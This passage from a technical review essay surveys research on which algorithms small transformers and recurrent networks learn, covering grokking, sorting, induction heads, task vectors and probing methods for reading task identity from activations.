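In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looks instead for what independently trained networks have in common. His method finds a small set of directions in the activations, called a core, and tests it by ablation. Removing the core should reduce accuracy to about chance, while keeping only the core should preserve it. He trained three two-layer transformers on addition modulo 53. They memorised their training examples early, but accuracy on new sums stayed near chance until about epoch 800 and then rose sharply, a delay known as grokking. Cores formed at the same time as this rise, and adding 1 to an input rotated the activations inside them. All three networks used rotations, but on different sets of circles. This supports the idea of a shared general method, but it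 can't settle the dispute about the clock, because both algorithms end with a point in the direction of the sum.

When Schiffman kept training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50, and the networks began using nearly all of the 26 possible circles. The penalty is proportional to the square of each weight, so spreading a computation across more circles reduces it. One circle with a strength of 1 has a penalty of 1, while two circles with a strength of 1/2 each have a combined penalty of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. When he switched off weight decay after grokking, the cores stayed compact.

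By the same reasoning, a larger modulus, which allows more circles, should shorten the delay before grokking. Schiffman found that it did, and that the delay was also roughly inversely proportional to the strength of the weight decay. With moduli of 11, 13 and 17, the networks hadn't grokked after 50,000 steps. So the number of equivalent ways to implement an algorithm may affect how soon networks learn it. Large language models also seem to have general circuits for addition. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a 28-neuron circuit of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B.

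### Composing permutations

Clock and pizza networks both get every sum right, so the difference between them hardly shows in their answers. Other pairs of algorithms agree on inputs like those in training but differ on longer ones. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found such a pair in transformer language models they trained or fine-tuned to follow objects through a series of rearrangements. If the objects start in the order ABC, swapping the first two gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA.

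A transformer could apply the rearrangements one at a time, but each step would take another layer. The associative algorithm uses fewer layers. It combines neighbouring pairs of rearrangements, then combines the results, so each layer doubles the number of rearrangements covered. Eight rearrangements take three layers. This works because the grouping doesn't affect the result, as long as the order stays the same.

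The parity-associative algorithm starts by working out whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, which is called its parity. Three objects have six possible orders. An even number of swaps from ABC can only lead to ABC, BCA or CAB, so parity rules out half. A transformer can compute parity in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence. The algorithm then finds the correct order among the remaining ones by combining neighbouring results, much as the associative algorithm does.

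Li and colleagues told the algorithms apart with activation patching and probes. For the patching, they took a sequence and a copy with a different first rearrangement. They ran the model on the copy, but replaced the activations in one layer, from the first position up to a chosen one, with those from the original. In the associative algorithm with eight rearrangements, the first one affects the final answer through position 2 after one layer, position 4 after two and position 8 after three. The patch therefore has to cover twice as many positions with each further layer to restore the original answer.

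The parity-associative algorithm produces the same pattern if the two sequences have the same parity. If their parities differ, information about the change reaches the last position early, and from then on only patching the whole sequence fully restores the answer. Probes provide a second check. With the parity-associative algorithm, one probe can read the parity from early layers, well before another can read the full order, whereas with the associative algorithm the parity becomes readable no sooner than the order.

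Models of various sizes and architectures consistently learned one of these two algorithms. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any of them applied the rearrangements one by one. Which algorithm a model learned was largely random, but training it first on an intermediate task that encouraged or discouraged the use of parity could steer it toward either one.

The associative algorithm generalises more reliably to long sequences, and Li and colleagues report that the difference is sometimes large. The parity shortcut is always correct, but they also report that models have difficulty implementing the remaining step robustly. A correct and useful early computation can therefore leave a network with a harder problem later.

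### Copying by position or by content

In the experiments on permutations, which algorithm a network learned depended on chance and earlier training. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) proved in *From Shortcut to Induction Head* that it can also depend on the variety of the training data. In their task, a trigger token appears twice in a sequence of otherwise random tokens. The network has to predict the token after the second trigger, which is always the same as the token after the first. An induction head is an attention mechanism that solves this by matching content. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

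The training sequences also allow a shortcut. Each sequence has ℓ random tokens before the first trigger and another ℓ between the token to be copied and the second trigger. If ℓ is 3, the triggers are at positions 4 and 9 and the token to be copied is at position 5. A network can therefore learn to copy the token at position 5 whenever the sequence ends at position 9. This shortcut gets every training example right, but it fails if the two stretches of random tokens have different lengths.

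Each length needs its own positional rule, such as "copy position 5 if the sequence ends at 9" or "copy position 6 if it ends at 11". Matching the trigger works at every length, so examples of all lengths strengthen the same rule. Kawata and colleagues capture this with the max-sum ratio,

R = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ / ℓ),

where q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with length ℓ, and the maximum and the sum run over all the lengths in the training data. It compares the strongest positional rule with the combined signal from all lengths. The division by ℓ is there because untrained attention is spread evenly over all tokens, which makes the signal from a long sequence weaker.

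If every sequence has ℓ = 10, the ratio is 1. If ℓ is equally likely to be any number from 10 to 19, the ratio falls to 0.139, and for 10 to 29 it falls to 0.088. Longer sequences also reduce the ratio, even without a wider range. For 100 to 109 it is 0.104, because 1/100 and 1/109 are nearly the same and so no single length stands out. However, the added variety from longer sequences requires more computation.

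Kawata and colleagues proved that below a certain ratio, the network learns the induction head and handles any combination of lengths that fits in its context. Above another threshold of similar size, it relies on the shortcut and fails on some combinations. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of different trigger tokens. The proof covers a one-layer transformer trained with one large step for each of its two weight matrices. The input at each position also includes the identity of the previous token, which a transformer normally needs an extra layer to work out. They report a similar transition in experiments with ordinary training. The variety of training tasks can have a comparable effect on in-context learning.

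### Two ways to sort a list

The starting weights alone can also determine which algorithm a network learns, as Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) show in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on the same data in the same order. The task was to sort 16 different whole numbers from a fixed range, such as 1 to 256. The network reads the numbers in random order and outputs them from smallest to largest, one at a time. It gets no position information, because a network that relies on absolute positions can't handle lists longer than those in training. All the trained networks sorted lists of 16 numbers perfectly.

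Gatmiry and colleagues then removed the second attention layer from each network. Some networks still sorted every list correctly, while the accuracy of almost all the others fell to nearly zero. The researchers call the networks that don't need the second attention layer single-stage and those that do two-stage. Every network needed the first attention layer. The two-stage networks could sort much longer lists almost perfectly, but the single-stage networks could not.

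The explanation starts with the gap between each number in the list and the next larger one. After the network outputs 40, it has to find the smallest number above 40. If that number is 41, the gap is 1. In a list of 16 numbers between 1 and 256, the average gap is about 15. With 128 numbers it is about 2, and with 256 the list contains the whole range, so every gap is 1. Single-stage networks fail on even short lists of consecutive numbers. Random lists of 16 numbers are almost never consecutive, so the networks can score 100% in training despite this weakness.

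At each step, a single-stage network attends most to the next number, but also to some larger ones. On lists of 16, it gives appreciable attention to about 3.6 numbers per step, compared with about 1.5 in each layer of a two-stage network. Gatmiry and colleagues hypothesise that attention selects a set of candidates and the MLPs then pick the right one. The set grows with list length, reaching 8.7 numbers at eight times the training length, compared with 3.1 in the first layer of a two-stage network.

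Two-stage networks seem to divide the work by gap size. When Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second attention layer, most two-stage networks still found the next number if the gap was 1, but not if it was large. In 23 two-stage networks trained on lists of 32 numbers up to 512, the researchers also forced one layer's attention onto a different number from the list and checked whether the network output that number. At larger gaps, it nearly always did when they redirected the second layer. When they redirected the first layer, along a path that bypasses the second layer's attention, some networks often output the chosen number at a gap of 1, but almost never at a gap of 20. For about 20% of inputs with a gap of 1, both interventions worked when applied separately.

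These interventions are good causal evidence that the first layer matters mainly for small gaps. They also show a simple form of selection at run time, since the gap influences which layer determines the answer. But the networks differ in how they divide the task between their layers, and a minority need the second layer even for a gap of 1.

Gatmiry and colleagues also suggest that the first layer helps the second by providing an upper limit for its search. If the current number is 250 and the first layer attends to 280, the second layer only has to search between them. This may explain why, at typical gaps, the second layer attends most to the correct next number 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first. To test the idea, the researchers kept the current number at 250 and forced the first layer to attend to various larger numbers. The second layer's main target usually lay between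 250 and the chosen number. It rose as they chose larger numbers and levelled off at about 300.

So the second layer uses information from the first. Gatmiry and colleagues hypothesize that this explains success on long lists, but that is less clear. The pattern did not hold when the number they chose was very close to 250, and in long lists the next number is usually very close. The first layer's ability to handle small gaps is therefore the better-supported explanation for the longest lists.

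The starting weights determine which of the two solutions a network learns, and experimenters can control them. In one set of experiments with numbers up to 128, Gatmiry and colleagues drew the starting weights of both layers at a scale of 0.01, and 26 of 100 networks became two-stage. Raising the second layer's scale to 0.013 made all 100 two-stage, while raising the first layer's scale to 0.012 instead made none of them two-stage. They suggest this may be because the layer with larger weights gets larger updates and learns first. If the first layer solves the task early, little error remains to train the second. When the second layer's starting weights were too large, however, some of the resulting two-stage networks divided the work less clearly and did worse on long lists.

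### When the simpler solution generalises better

In sorting, the solution that uses less of the network generalises worse, contrary to the common intuition that networks tend to learn simple solutions and that simple solutions generalise best. Gatmiry and colleagues found the reverse when they trained the same two-layer architecture to find the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, this time allowing duplicates. Some networks again used the second attention layer, but the single-stage networks, which didn't use it, did better on longer lists.

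The two kinds of network fail on different inputs. Two-stage networks do badly when many numbers are close to the minimum, which is rare in lists of 16 and common in long ones. Single-stage networks do better on these lists but worse on lists with duplicates. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that duplicates are hard because attention exponentiates scores to get weights, so n copies of the second-smallest number together get n times the weight of one copy. To outweigh them, the minimum's score has to be higher by more than log n, which is about 4.6 for 100 copies. The extra layer may help create this margin. They offer this explanation as a hypothesis and leave a detailed analysis for later work.

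In a third task, the network had to make change by always using the largest coin that fits. For a target of 20 and coins of 1, 5 and 12, the remaining amounts are 8, 3, 2, 1 and 0. As in sorting, networks that relied more on the second layer tended to generalise better, but the relationship was weaker and many networks fell between the two types.

Single-stage sorting seems to fail because a single attention head has to distinguish all the numbers on its own, not because of the number of stages. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained sorting networks with two attention heads in each layer, single-stage networks also sorted long lists, and so did networks with only one layer. Training on more varied gaps between numbers can also reduce the failure. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 32 numbers got 89% of a list of 32 consecutive numbers right, and those trained on lists of 64 made no mistakes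 on a list of 64 consecutive numbers. Conversely, some two-stage networks trained on lists of fewer than 16 numbers didn't generalise well.

The effects of starting weights, data and architecture also depend on one another. At a given scale of starting weights, nearly all sorting networks were single-stage when the numbers went up to 64, and most were two-stage when they went up to 512. With numbers up to 256, networks with 32 dimensions per token were all two-stage, and those with 80 dimensions were all single-stage. Gatmiry and colleagues think networks start to use the second layer when the task is hard for their capacity. That would explain why the random seed matters most at intermediate difficulty, where training can easily find either solution.

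Whether the simpler solution generalises better depends on which inputs it gets wrong and how common they are outside training. Single-stage sorting fails on small gaps, and longer lists have more of them. The positional shortcut of Kawata and colleagues fails when two lengths differ, which never happens in their training data. Neither weakness lowers training accuracy much, because the inputs that trigger it are rare or absent in training.

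## Small networks trained on many tasks

To study how neural networks choose between tasks, researchers train small networks on sets of tasks they have written themselves. Because the researchers know which task each input belongs to, they can compare this with what they find inside the network.

### Recurrent networks and shared motifs

Neuroscientists have trained recurrent networks on many tasks. The units in these networks feed back into one another, so activity at one moment depends on activity just before it. Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019) trained one on 20 related cognitive tasks at once. Márton, Zhou and Rajan, in *Linking task structure and neural network dynamics*, report that several groups of units emerged in this network. Some were active in more than one task, and tasks that seemed similar used the same group.

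In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) looked for the computations behind this kind of sharing by training recurrent networks on 15 tasks and mapping the networks' fixed points. A fixed point is a pattern of activity that stays the same as long as the input does. For example, a network can remember a direction after the stimulus has gone by having a ring of fixed points, one for each direction. Driscoll and her co-authors use the term dynamical motif for a set of fixed points that carries out one computation. According to The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills*, two tasks that needed working memory used the same memory motif. When the researchers deleted a cluster of units, only the tasks that relied on that cluster's motifs got worse.

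The deletions show that the network uses the clusters to perform its tasks and that tasks share them. The network doesn't have to work out which task it is doing, because its input specifies the task. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* describes the inputs of this battery as four channels that carry noisy sensory signals, one that signals when to hold still, and 15 that indicate the task, with exactly one of the 15 on. These 15 channels work like the control bits in the parity problem. Their signal stays constant throughout a trial, and a different constant input gives the network different fixed points without changing its weights. Selecting a task at run time therefore doesn't require a switch that turns one circuit on and the others off.

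Networks that had learned related tasks reused motifs from those tasks when learning a new one, The Transmitter reports. Without relevant earlier training, networks struggled with the new task and their results varied. This is selection by training, in which the order of the tasks helps determine which solution the network learns.

Specialised groups of units don't always appear. Márton and colleagues discuss experiments by Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues (2022), who trained recurrent networks on five common tasks from neuroscience. Distinct groups emerged for only two of the tasks. In one, a context cue determines which of two inputs matters, and in the other, the network matches stimuli across a delay. To test whether the groups mattered, the researchers built substitute networks by drawing weights at random from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the trained weights. The substitutes did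 worse on these two tasks but not on the other three. Márton and colleagues explain that in an undifferentiated network, an input changes all the units' activity together, whereas a context cue can affect separate groups differently. On this account, specialised groups form when a network has to treat the same input in different ways.

### Crossed tasks and nested tasks

Shared motifs don't imply that the tasks form a tree. *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* describes four tasks that combine two choices. In the Delay tasks, the stimulus stays visible until the network responds, while in the Memory tasks it disappears before the response. The network reports the direction of the stimulus in the Pro versions and the opposite direction in the Anti versions.

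| | Stimulus stays | Stimulus disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | DelayPro | MemoryPro |
| Opposite direction | DelayAnti | MemoryAnti |

Like the earlier parity tasks that shared results in pairs, these four tasks don't fit a tree. Dividing them by memory first separates DelayAnti from MemoryAnti, although both require reversing the direction, and dividing them by direction first separates the two Memory tasks. A network that reuses one motif for memory and another for reversal is structured like a grid.

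To test whether a network recovers a hierarchy, experimenters have to build one into the tasks. Minniti and colleagues did this in their parity experiments, as did Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, by making some tasks build on the results of others. But both groups inferred the networks' structure from the order or speed of learning. A more direct test would reconstruct a tree from the trained network's activations or components and compare it with the one built into the tasks.

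### Retrieving a task or learning a new one

In-context learning has no input channel that specifies the task, so the network has to rely on task retrieval or task learning, as in the earlier dice example.

Whether a transformer memorises its training tasks or learns a general solution depends on how varied those tasks are. In regression problems, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found a threshold of task diversity below which networks memorise their training tasks and above which they learn new tasks in context. Park, Lubana and Tanaka (2025) studied the shift between memorisation and generalisation as a competition between algorithms. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) found that a general solution can appear during training and later give way to memorisation as the network sees more data from each task.

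Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on three kinds of sequence to see what the two kinds of inference look like inside a network. The first kind is rolls of a biased six-sided die. The second is symbols from a Markov chain, in which the probability of each symbol depends on the one before it. The third is inputs and noisy outputs of a linear function. Each die, chain or function is one task, and the network never sees a label for it.

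### Task vectors as averages

Yan and colleagues define a task vector as a centred average. Let h_t be the activations in the residual stream at position t in some layer, and μ_t their average over all tasks. The task vector of task k is

θ_k = lim (E[h_t | task k] − μ_t) as t → ∞.

A task vector is the average activation for one task after a long context, minus the average over all tasks. For example, if activations had only two dimensions and the averages for dice A, B and C were (5, 1), (2, 4) and (2, 1), the overall average would be (3, 2), and the task vectors would be (2, −1), (−1, 2) and (−1, −1).

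With a short context, the network can't yet be sure of the task. Yan and colleagues propose that its activations are then a mixture:

h_t ≈ μ_t + Σ_k β_k θ_k + ν,

where the coefficients β_k are non-negative and add up to 1, and the vector ν depends only on the current token. Their strongest claim is that each β_k approximates the posterior probability of task k. If the rolls so far give A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the task part of the activations should be about (0.8, −0.1). As the evidence for A accumulates, it should move towards (2, −1).

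This description fitted networks trained on three tasks well. At the end of the context, the task and the current token together explained at least 97.5% of the variation in activations for dice, and at least about 92% for the other two kinds of sequence. The coefficients followed the exact posterior as the context grew. In the middle of the Markov network, the task with the largest coefficient was essentially always the most probable task. When random vectors of the same length replaced the task vectors, this was true only 72% of the time.

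The mixture fitted less well in the last layers of the Markov and regression networks. In those layers, the activations mostly encode the upcoming prediction, in which the task and the current token are no longer separate. Yan and colleagues therefore make their claims about the middle layers.

Averaging by task requires the experimenter to know the tasks, which is the problem Kaarel and his co-author raised about tasks defined in advance. So Yan and colleagues also tried to recover the task vectors without labels, by removing the effect of the current token from the activations and then clustering them. Every cluster contained sequences from a single task, and the resulting vectors worked as well as the averages. In a Markov network trained on 64 additional rare tasks, the labels from this method agreed with the posterior 99% of the time, compared with only 51% without the correction for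 the current token.

### What the two theorems prove

The first theorem shows that later layers can turn accurate posterior weights in the activations into predictions. It assumes that the coefficients equal the posterior probabilities, that the task and token vectors are linearly independent, that every next token always has some minimum probability, and that the average activations meet a technical condition. Under these assumptions, two further transformer blocks and a suitable output layer can compute the Bayesian prediction to any desired accuracy.

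The proof builds these blocks explicitly. The first has a hidden unit for every pair of a task and a token, so three tasks and six tokens need 18 units. Each unit computes max(0, p + m − 1), where p is the probability of its task, and m is 1 if the current token is the unit's token and 0 otherwise. Suppose a task has a probability of 0.6 and the current token is 4. The unit for that task and token 4 outputs 0.6, and the unit for that task and token 2 outputs 0. Each unit's output is multiplied by the next-token probabilities for its pair, and the sum of these products is the Bayesian average. The second block takes logarithms, which the output layer converts back into probabilities. Like the constructions of Bai and colleagues, this proves that a transformer can do the computation but not that training produces one that does.

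The second theorem is about new tasks. The six probabilities of a die add up to 1, so they can vary in five independent directions. The task vectors of three dice span only a plane. A network that predicts every possible die accurately needs distinguishable activations for all of them, and a plane has limited room for points that must stay a certain distance apart. If similar activations always lead to similar predictions, some of the activations for new dice therefore have to leave the plane. They must do so by a distance of at least

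(c − δ)/L − C/(2^(d/k) − 1),

where d is the number of independent directions in which predictions vary, k is the dimension of the task-vector subspace, δ is the prediction error, L measures how sharply predictions change with the activations, and c and C are constants. The subtracted term is small only when d is much larger than k. For dice with three main tasks, d/k is 2.5, so the theorem gives at best a weak guarantee, and the evidence has to come from experiments. It also doesn't say in which direction the activations leave the subspace.

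### Steering between tasks

The coefficients could match the posterior even if the network never uses them. To test this, Yan and colleagues replaced the task part of the activations at each position with a random mixture of task vectors and left everything else unchanged. If later layers use the mixture as a set of probabilities, the network should predict what a Bayesian would predict with those probabilities.

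The network's predictions came close to this target. The KL divergence between them, which measures how much two distributions differ, fell from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains and from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice. In the regression task, the typical error fell from 2.8 to 1.1.

Two controls on the Markov network rule out simpler explanations. The first tested whether the network uses only the most probable task. When the researchers inserted only that task's vector, the divergence from the target mixture was 0.092, compared with 0.062 for the full mixture. The second tested whether any vectors in the same plane would work. When they kept the plane but gave each task another task's vector, the divergence was 0.198, nearly as high as without steering.

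This is causal evidence that the network's task vectors control its prediction and that it combines tasks in proportion to their probability. When the context doesn't make the task clear, these networks behave more like the weighted sum of parities than like the simplest version of circuits plus a classifier, which would pick a single task.

### Two subspaces in one network

To get retrieval and learning in one network, Yan and colleagues changed the mixture of training tasks. Three main tasks supplied 90% of the sequences, and up to 1,024 minor tasks shared the other 10%. The researchers then tested the networks on out-of-distribution (OOD) tasks, which were new random dice, chains and functions. These tasks were OOD only in that the networks weren't trained on them. The same random process generated both the OOD tasks and the training tasks.

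With many minor tasks, the networks' predictions came closer to those of a predictor that learns each new task from its context. For a die, this predictor counts the rolls of each face and adds one to each count. Activations on out-of-distribution tasks also moved away from the subspace of the main task vectors, until they were nearly orthogonal to it.

The researchers then suppressed, in the middle layers, either the task subspace or a small set of directions orthogonal to it. They measured the damage as a share of the in-context gain, which is how much the context lowers the error.

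| Sequences | Suppressed subspace | Loss of gain, main tasks | Loss of gain, OOD tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | task | 211% | 12% |
| Dice | orthogonal | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | task | 132% | 13% |
| Markov chains | orthogonal | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | task | 84% | −1% |
| Regression | orthogonal | 3% | 85% |

Each intervention damaged one kind of inference and left the other mostly intact, a pattern known as a double dissociation. Suppressing random orthogonal directions removed only 2% to 3% of the gain on out-of-distribution tasks.

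A loss of more than 100% means that the network predicts worse than it would with no context. Suppose the context lowers the average error from 1.7 to 1.5, a gain of 0.2. An intervention that raises the error back to 1.7 erases 100% of the gain, and one that raises it to 1.92 erases 210%. This probably happens because the intervention subtracts more than the whole task component. For dice it subtracts 1.5 times the component, so an activation that pointed 2 units towards die A ends up pointing 1 unit away from it. Later layers then receive evidence against the correct die rather than no evidence. When Yan and colleagues repeated the experiment with new random seeds, the figure for dice was 177% instead of 211%, but the dissociation appeared every time.

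The researchers searched for the second set of directions only among those orthogonal to the task subspace, so the table alone can't show that the two kinds of inference are naturally orthogonal. They therefore searched a Markov network, without this restriction, for the directions that matter most for OOD predictions. From the third layer onwards, these overlapped with the task subspace no more than random directions would. Near-orthogonality is common by chance in 128 dimensions, but here it developed during training. In the middle layer they tracked, the overlap was at first five to nine times the chance level, and it fell as the network became able to learn new tasks.

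The orthogonal directions seem to carry running statistics of the context. In the last layer, the frequencies of the rolls so far accounted for about 88% of the variation along these directions in the dice network, and the frequencies of transitions from the current symbol accounted for about 75% in the Markov network. But in the first layers of the Markov network, such simple statistics explained almost none of the variation, although suppressing the directions there was just as harmful.

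In the first four layers of the Markov network, however, the directions from which a probe could best read the transition statistics lay mostly inside the task subspace. Yan and colleagues explain that the network also represents which main tasks a new task resembles. So a probe can find information about a new task in a different place from the one the network relies on.

### How much data each task gets

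As the number of minor tasks grows, each one gets less data. Each supplies 2.5% of the training sequences when there are four, and about 0.01% when there are 1,024. The shift from retrieval to learning could therefore be due to scarce data or to limited room for memorising tasks. Yan and colleagues distinguished between these explanations using Markov chains.

Networks of every size shifted from retrieving to learning, but larger ones did so only with more minor tasks. The change came at about 32 minor tasks with 32 dimensions per token, about 150 with 128 dimensions, and nearly 400 with 512. When the researchers held each minor task's share of the data constant, the network kept retrieving with as many as 256 minor tasks, whereas with a shrinking share it had already begun to favour learning by that point.

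They conclude that data per task drives the shift and that model size only affects where it occurs. The evidence supports this, with two reservations. Size has a large effect, since a network 16 times as wide could handle about 12 times as many tasks before it shifted. The constant-share test also could not go much further, because 1,024 minor tasks would need 160% of the data. The preference for retrieval was already weaker at 256 tasks than at 64.

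In networks with many minor tasks, learning replaced retrieval as training went on. But when Yan and colleagues extended training from 30,000 to 100,000 steps on Markov chains with eight symbols, the number of tasks needed for the shift from retrieval to learning roughly doubled. Longer training gives the network more examples of every task, which makes the tasks easier to memorise. This result agrees with the transient solutions that Carroll and colleagues found.

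### When the context has no short summary

In all three kinds of sequence, once the task is known, the next token depends at most on the current one, so a network can replace a long context with a set of probabilities for the tasks. Yan and colleagues also tested Markov chains in which the next symbol depends on up to ten previous symbols. They found the same structure, as long as the analysis included all the relevant symbols. For chains that depend on five symbols, the task and the current symbol left 77% of the variation in activations unexplained, while the task and the last five symbols left 2%.

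Task vectors did not form when the tasks were strings of brackets. Each task was a balanced string of 20 brackets, such as one that begins "(()(", scattered in order among random digits. The number of brackets still open, a compact summary of the string so far, left 58% to 84% of the variation in activations unexplained, depending on the layer. The full sequence of brackets so far left only about 3% unexplained, and a probe could tell apart all 35 possible sequences of seven brackets with 98.6% accuracy. The network had kept the history instead of reducing it to a belief about the task, so its activations never settled into the fixed pattern for each task that the definition of a task vector assumes.

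One can still compute an average activation for each bracket string and subtract the overall average, but the result wouldn't mean what it does for dice. The same could happen with a language model, where researchers usually can't check whether the assumption holds.

### From dice to language models

Yan and colleagues used toy tasks, so they could compare the coefficients with an exact posterior and be sure that a test task was new. Neither is possible with a language model, because nobody has a list of its training tasks or their probabilities.

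The three main toy tasks are also independent random draws, so they have no designed relations. Three tasks are too few to show whether the network organises larger sets of tasks as a tree, because three task vectors form a triangle either way. Within each experiment, the tasks differ only in their numbers. Two dice need the same algorithm with different probabilities, while translating and sorting need different algorithms. So these experiments show how a network can represent which task it is doing, but not how that representation would trigger one algorithm rather than another.

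Yan and colleagues looked for similar patterns in 12 pretrained models from seven families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 12 word tasks, such as translating from English to French or giving antonyms, and paired each with an unnatural variant, such as writing the input word twice or spelling the answer backwards. At each model's best layer, somewhere near the middle, the task vectors accounted for 51% to 70% of the variation in activations on the ordinary tasks. On the variants, they accounted for at most 12% in 11 of the models. They accounted for 41% in the other model, Gemma-3-4B, but for nearly as much on ordinary prose that contained no task.

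The low figures for the variants are weak evidence that models learn new tasks by a separate mechanism. The vectors came only from the 12 ordinary tasks, so they might fit any other task poorly, even a familiar one. The results on ordinary tasks are more informative. The largest coefficient identified the right task out of five about as often as chance after one example, and at least 97% of the time in every model after four. But a model can represent a task without doing it well. With 20 examples, the coefficients always identified the task in Meta-Llama-3-8B, although the model's median accuracy on the first token of the answer was only 8%.

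Yan and colleagues also treated a persona as a task. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a list of statements that a certain kind of person might make, and used coefficients to measure how strongly its activations pointed to each of three personas. With no statements, each persona had a coefficient of 1/3. With 128 statements typical of a psychopath, the coefficient for that persona was 0.95. When they mixed statements from two personas, the coefficients changed almost linearly with the proportions of the mixture.

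The experiments on pretrained models included no interventions, so these results show that the activations carry information about the task, but not that the models use it. In a yes-or-no version of the persona test, the coefficient correlated at 0.92 with how strongly the model favoured the persona's answer, but both increase with the number of statements in the prompt, so they could rise together without one causing the other.

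## Reading the current task and its relations to other tasks from activations

Yan and colleagues identified the current task in language models by comparing activations with the average for each task. A more common method is to train a probe. An experimenter runs the model on many prompts for each task and records the activations h at one layer and one token. A linear probe gives each task k the score w_k · h + b_k and picks the task with the highest score. Training adjusts only w_k and b_k, and the experimenter then tests the probe on new prompts. With 14 equally common tasks, guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

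A probe's high accuracy at identifying the task shows that the activations differ between tasks. But prompts for different tasks usually also differ in wording, length and layout, and the probe can use any of these differences.

### Controls for format, vocabulary and architecture

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) give an example of this problem in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They gave the open-weight model Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, meant to test deduction, induction and abduction (inference to the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning every time. However, each type came from a single benchmark, so a probe that only told the benchmarks apart would have done just as well. The number of answer options can't fully explain the result, because the probe was still nearly perfect on the two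 benchmarks with four options, when the one with two was left out.

The researchers then used regression to remove everything in the activations that they could predict from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance level, and they concluded that it had only detected format. This conclusion is too strong, because each type of reasoning came from a single, different benchmark. Removing the effect of the benchmark therefore gives all three types the same average activation, which would defeat a linear probe even if the model did represent the type of reasoning. So the experiment can't show whether the probe had detected format or type of reasoning. A better design would put questions of every type into several formats and test the probe on a format that wasn't in its training data.

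Vocabulary causes a similar problem. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of grammatical categories. Many words occur almost exclusively in one category, so a probe may get the category right just by recognising the word. Similarly, prompts that ask for capitals are full of country names, which a probe may recognise instead of the task. One solution is to compare tasks that use the same words, such as picking the first word of a list and picking the last. Another is to train the same classifier on counts of the tokens in the prompt, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) does. If the counts predict the task as well as the activations do, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model represents anything beyond the words.

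A probe can also succeed by memorising. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) checks for this by giving each word a random label and training a second probe to predict these labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. If these are 95% and 60%, selectivity is 35 points.

Finally, as with the parity probe, the experimenter should compare the result with one from an untrained copy of the network, because only the improvement over that copy is due to training. Even a probe that passes all these checks doesn't show that the model uses the information.

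### Task identity at most tokens, transferable states at few

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, compared the tokens where a probe can identify the task with the tokens whose activations can transfer it to another prompt. Their main results are for the pretrained Gemma V3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They used 14 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, naming a country's capital and picking the middle word out of five. Each prompt was a list of worked examples, and all tasks used the same format tokens, with "Q:" before each question and "A:" before each answer.

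Once a prompt contained one complete example, linear probes identified the task almost perfectly from the activations at any format token. Accuracy was also high for nine list tasks with a shared vocabulary, so differences in vocabulary can't explain the whole result.

To test for transfer, the researchers took the activation at one token in a prompt with eight examples and used it to overwrite the activation at the corresponding token, in the same layer, of a prompt without examples. If the model then does the task, the activation carries enough information to set it up. The transfer worked for most tasks when the token was the colon just before the answer, usually in a middle layer. With the other format tokens, accuracy was close to zero for most tasks. Picking the first of five words was one exception. Li and colleagues think such exceptions probably occur because the answer sometimes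 starts with the same token as the question.

The model's activations carry information about the task throughout the prompt, but a state that can set up the task mostly forms just before the model needs it. Tasks with several parts show the same pattern. In one, the model had to give an antonym, a capital and a French translation, so that "upper, Greece, artists" became "lower, Athens, artistes". In these tasks, copying the activation at the colon before the answer transferred only the first part. The states for later parts seem to form at the commas between the answers. When researchers copied the activation at a comma to the corresponding comma in a prompt without examples, Gemma V3 27B got the next part right 41% of the time, but the remaining parts less than 1% of the time.

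The two kinds of information partly overlap. In the 27B model, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the other format tokens and tested it on the colon before the answer. It identified list operations 74.5% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, and all other tasks 100% of the time. The colon where the transferable state forms therefore also carries information about task identity, partly in the same directions as the other format tokens. The activation from the colon after Q could also partly set up the task when the researchers inserted it at the colon before the answer, so part of the contrast between tokens depends on where they insert the activation.

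The method largely failed on two of the 14 tasks: counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. In all three Gemma models, with 32 examples, the transferred state recovered less than half of the accuracy the model reached with the examples in its prompt. Such tasks may depend on activations at several tokens or layers, which a test of one token and one layer at a time would miss. Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters showed the same overall pattern, although the tasks that were hard to transfer differed somewhat.

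Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, found an even larger gap between reading a task from activations and transferring it in Llama-3.2-3B. A probe identified the task perfectly from the last token of the examples, but replacing that token's activation with one from another task never changed which task the model performed. Replacing the activations at all the example answers did change it for some pairs of tasks. Their prompts, unlike those of Li and colleagues, still contained examples of the original task, so the model could recover that task from the tokens they left unchanged. The study is small, with ten test inputs for most pairs.

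### Grouping puzzles by layout and by action

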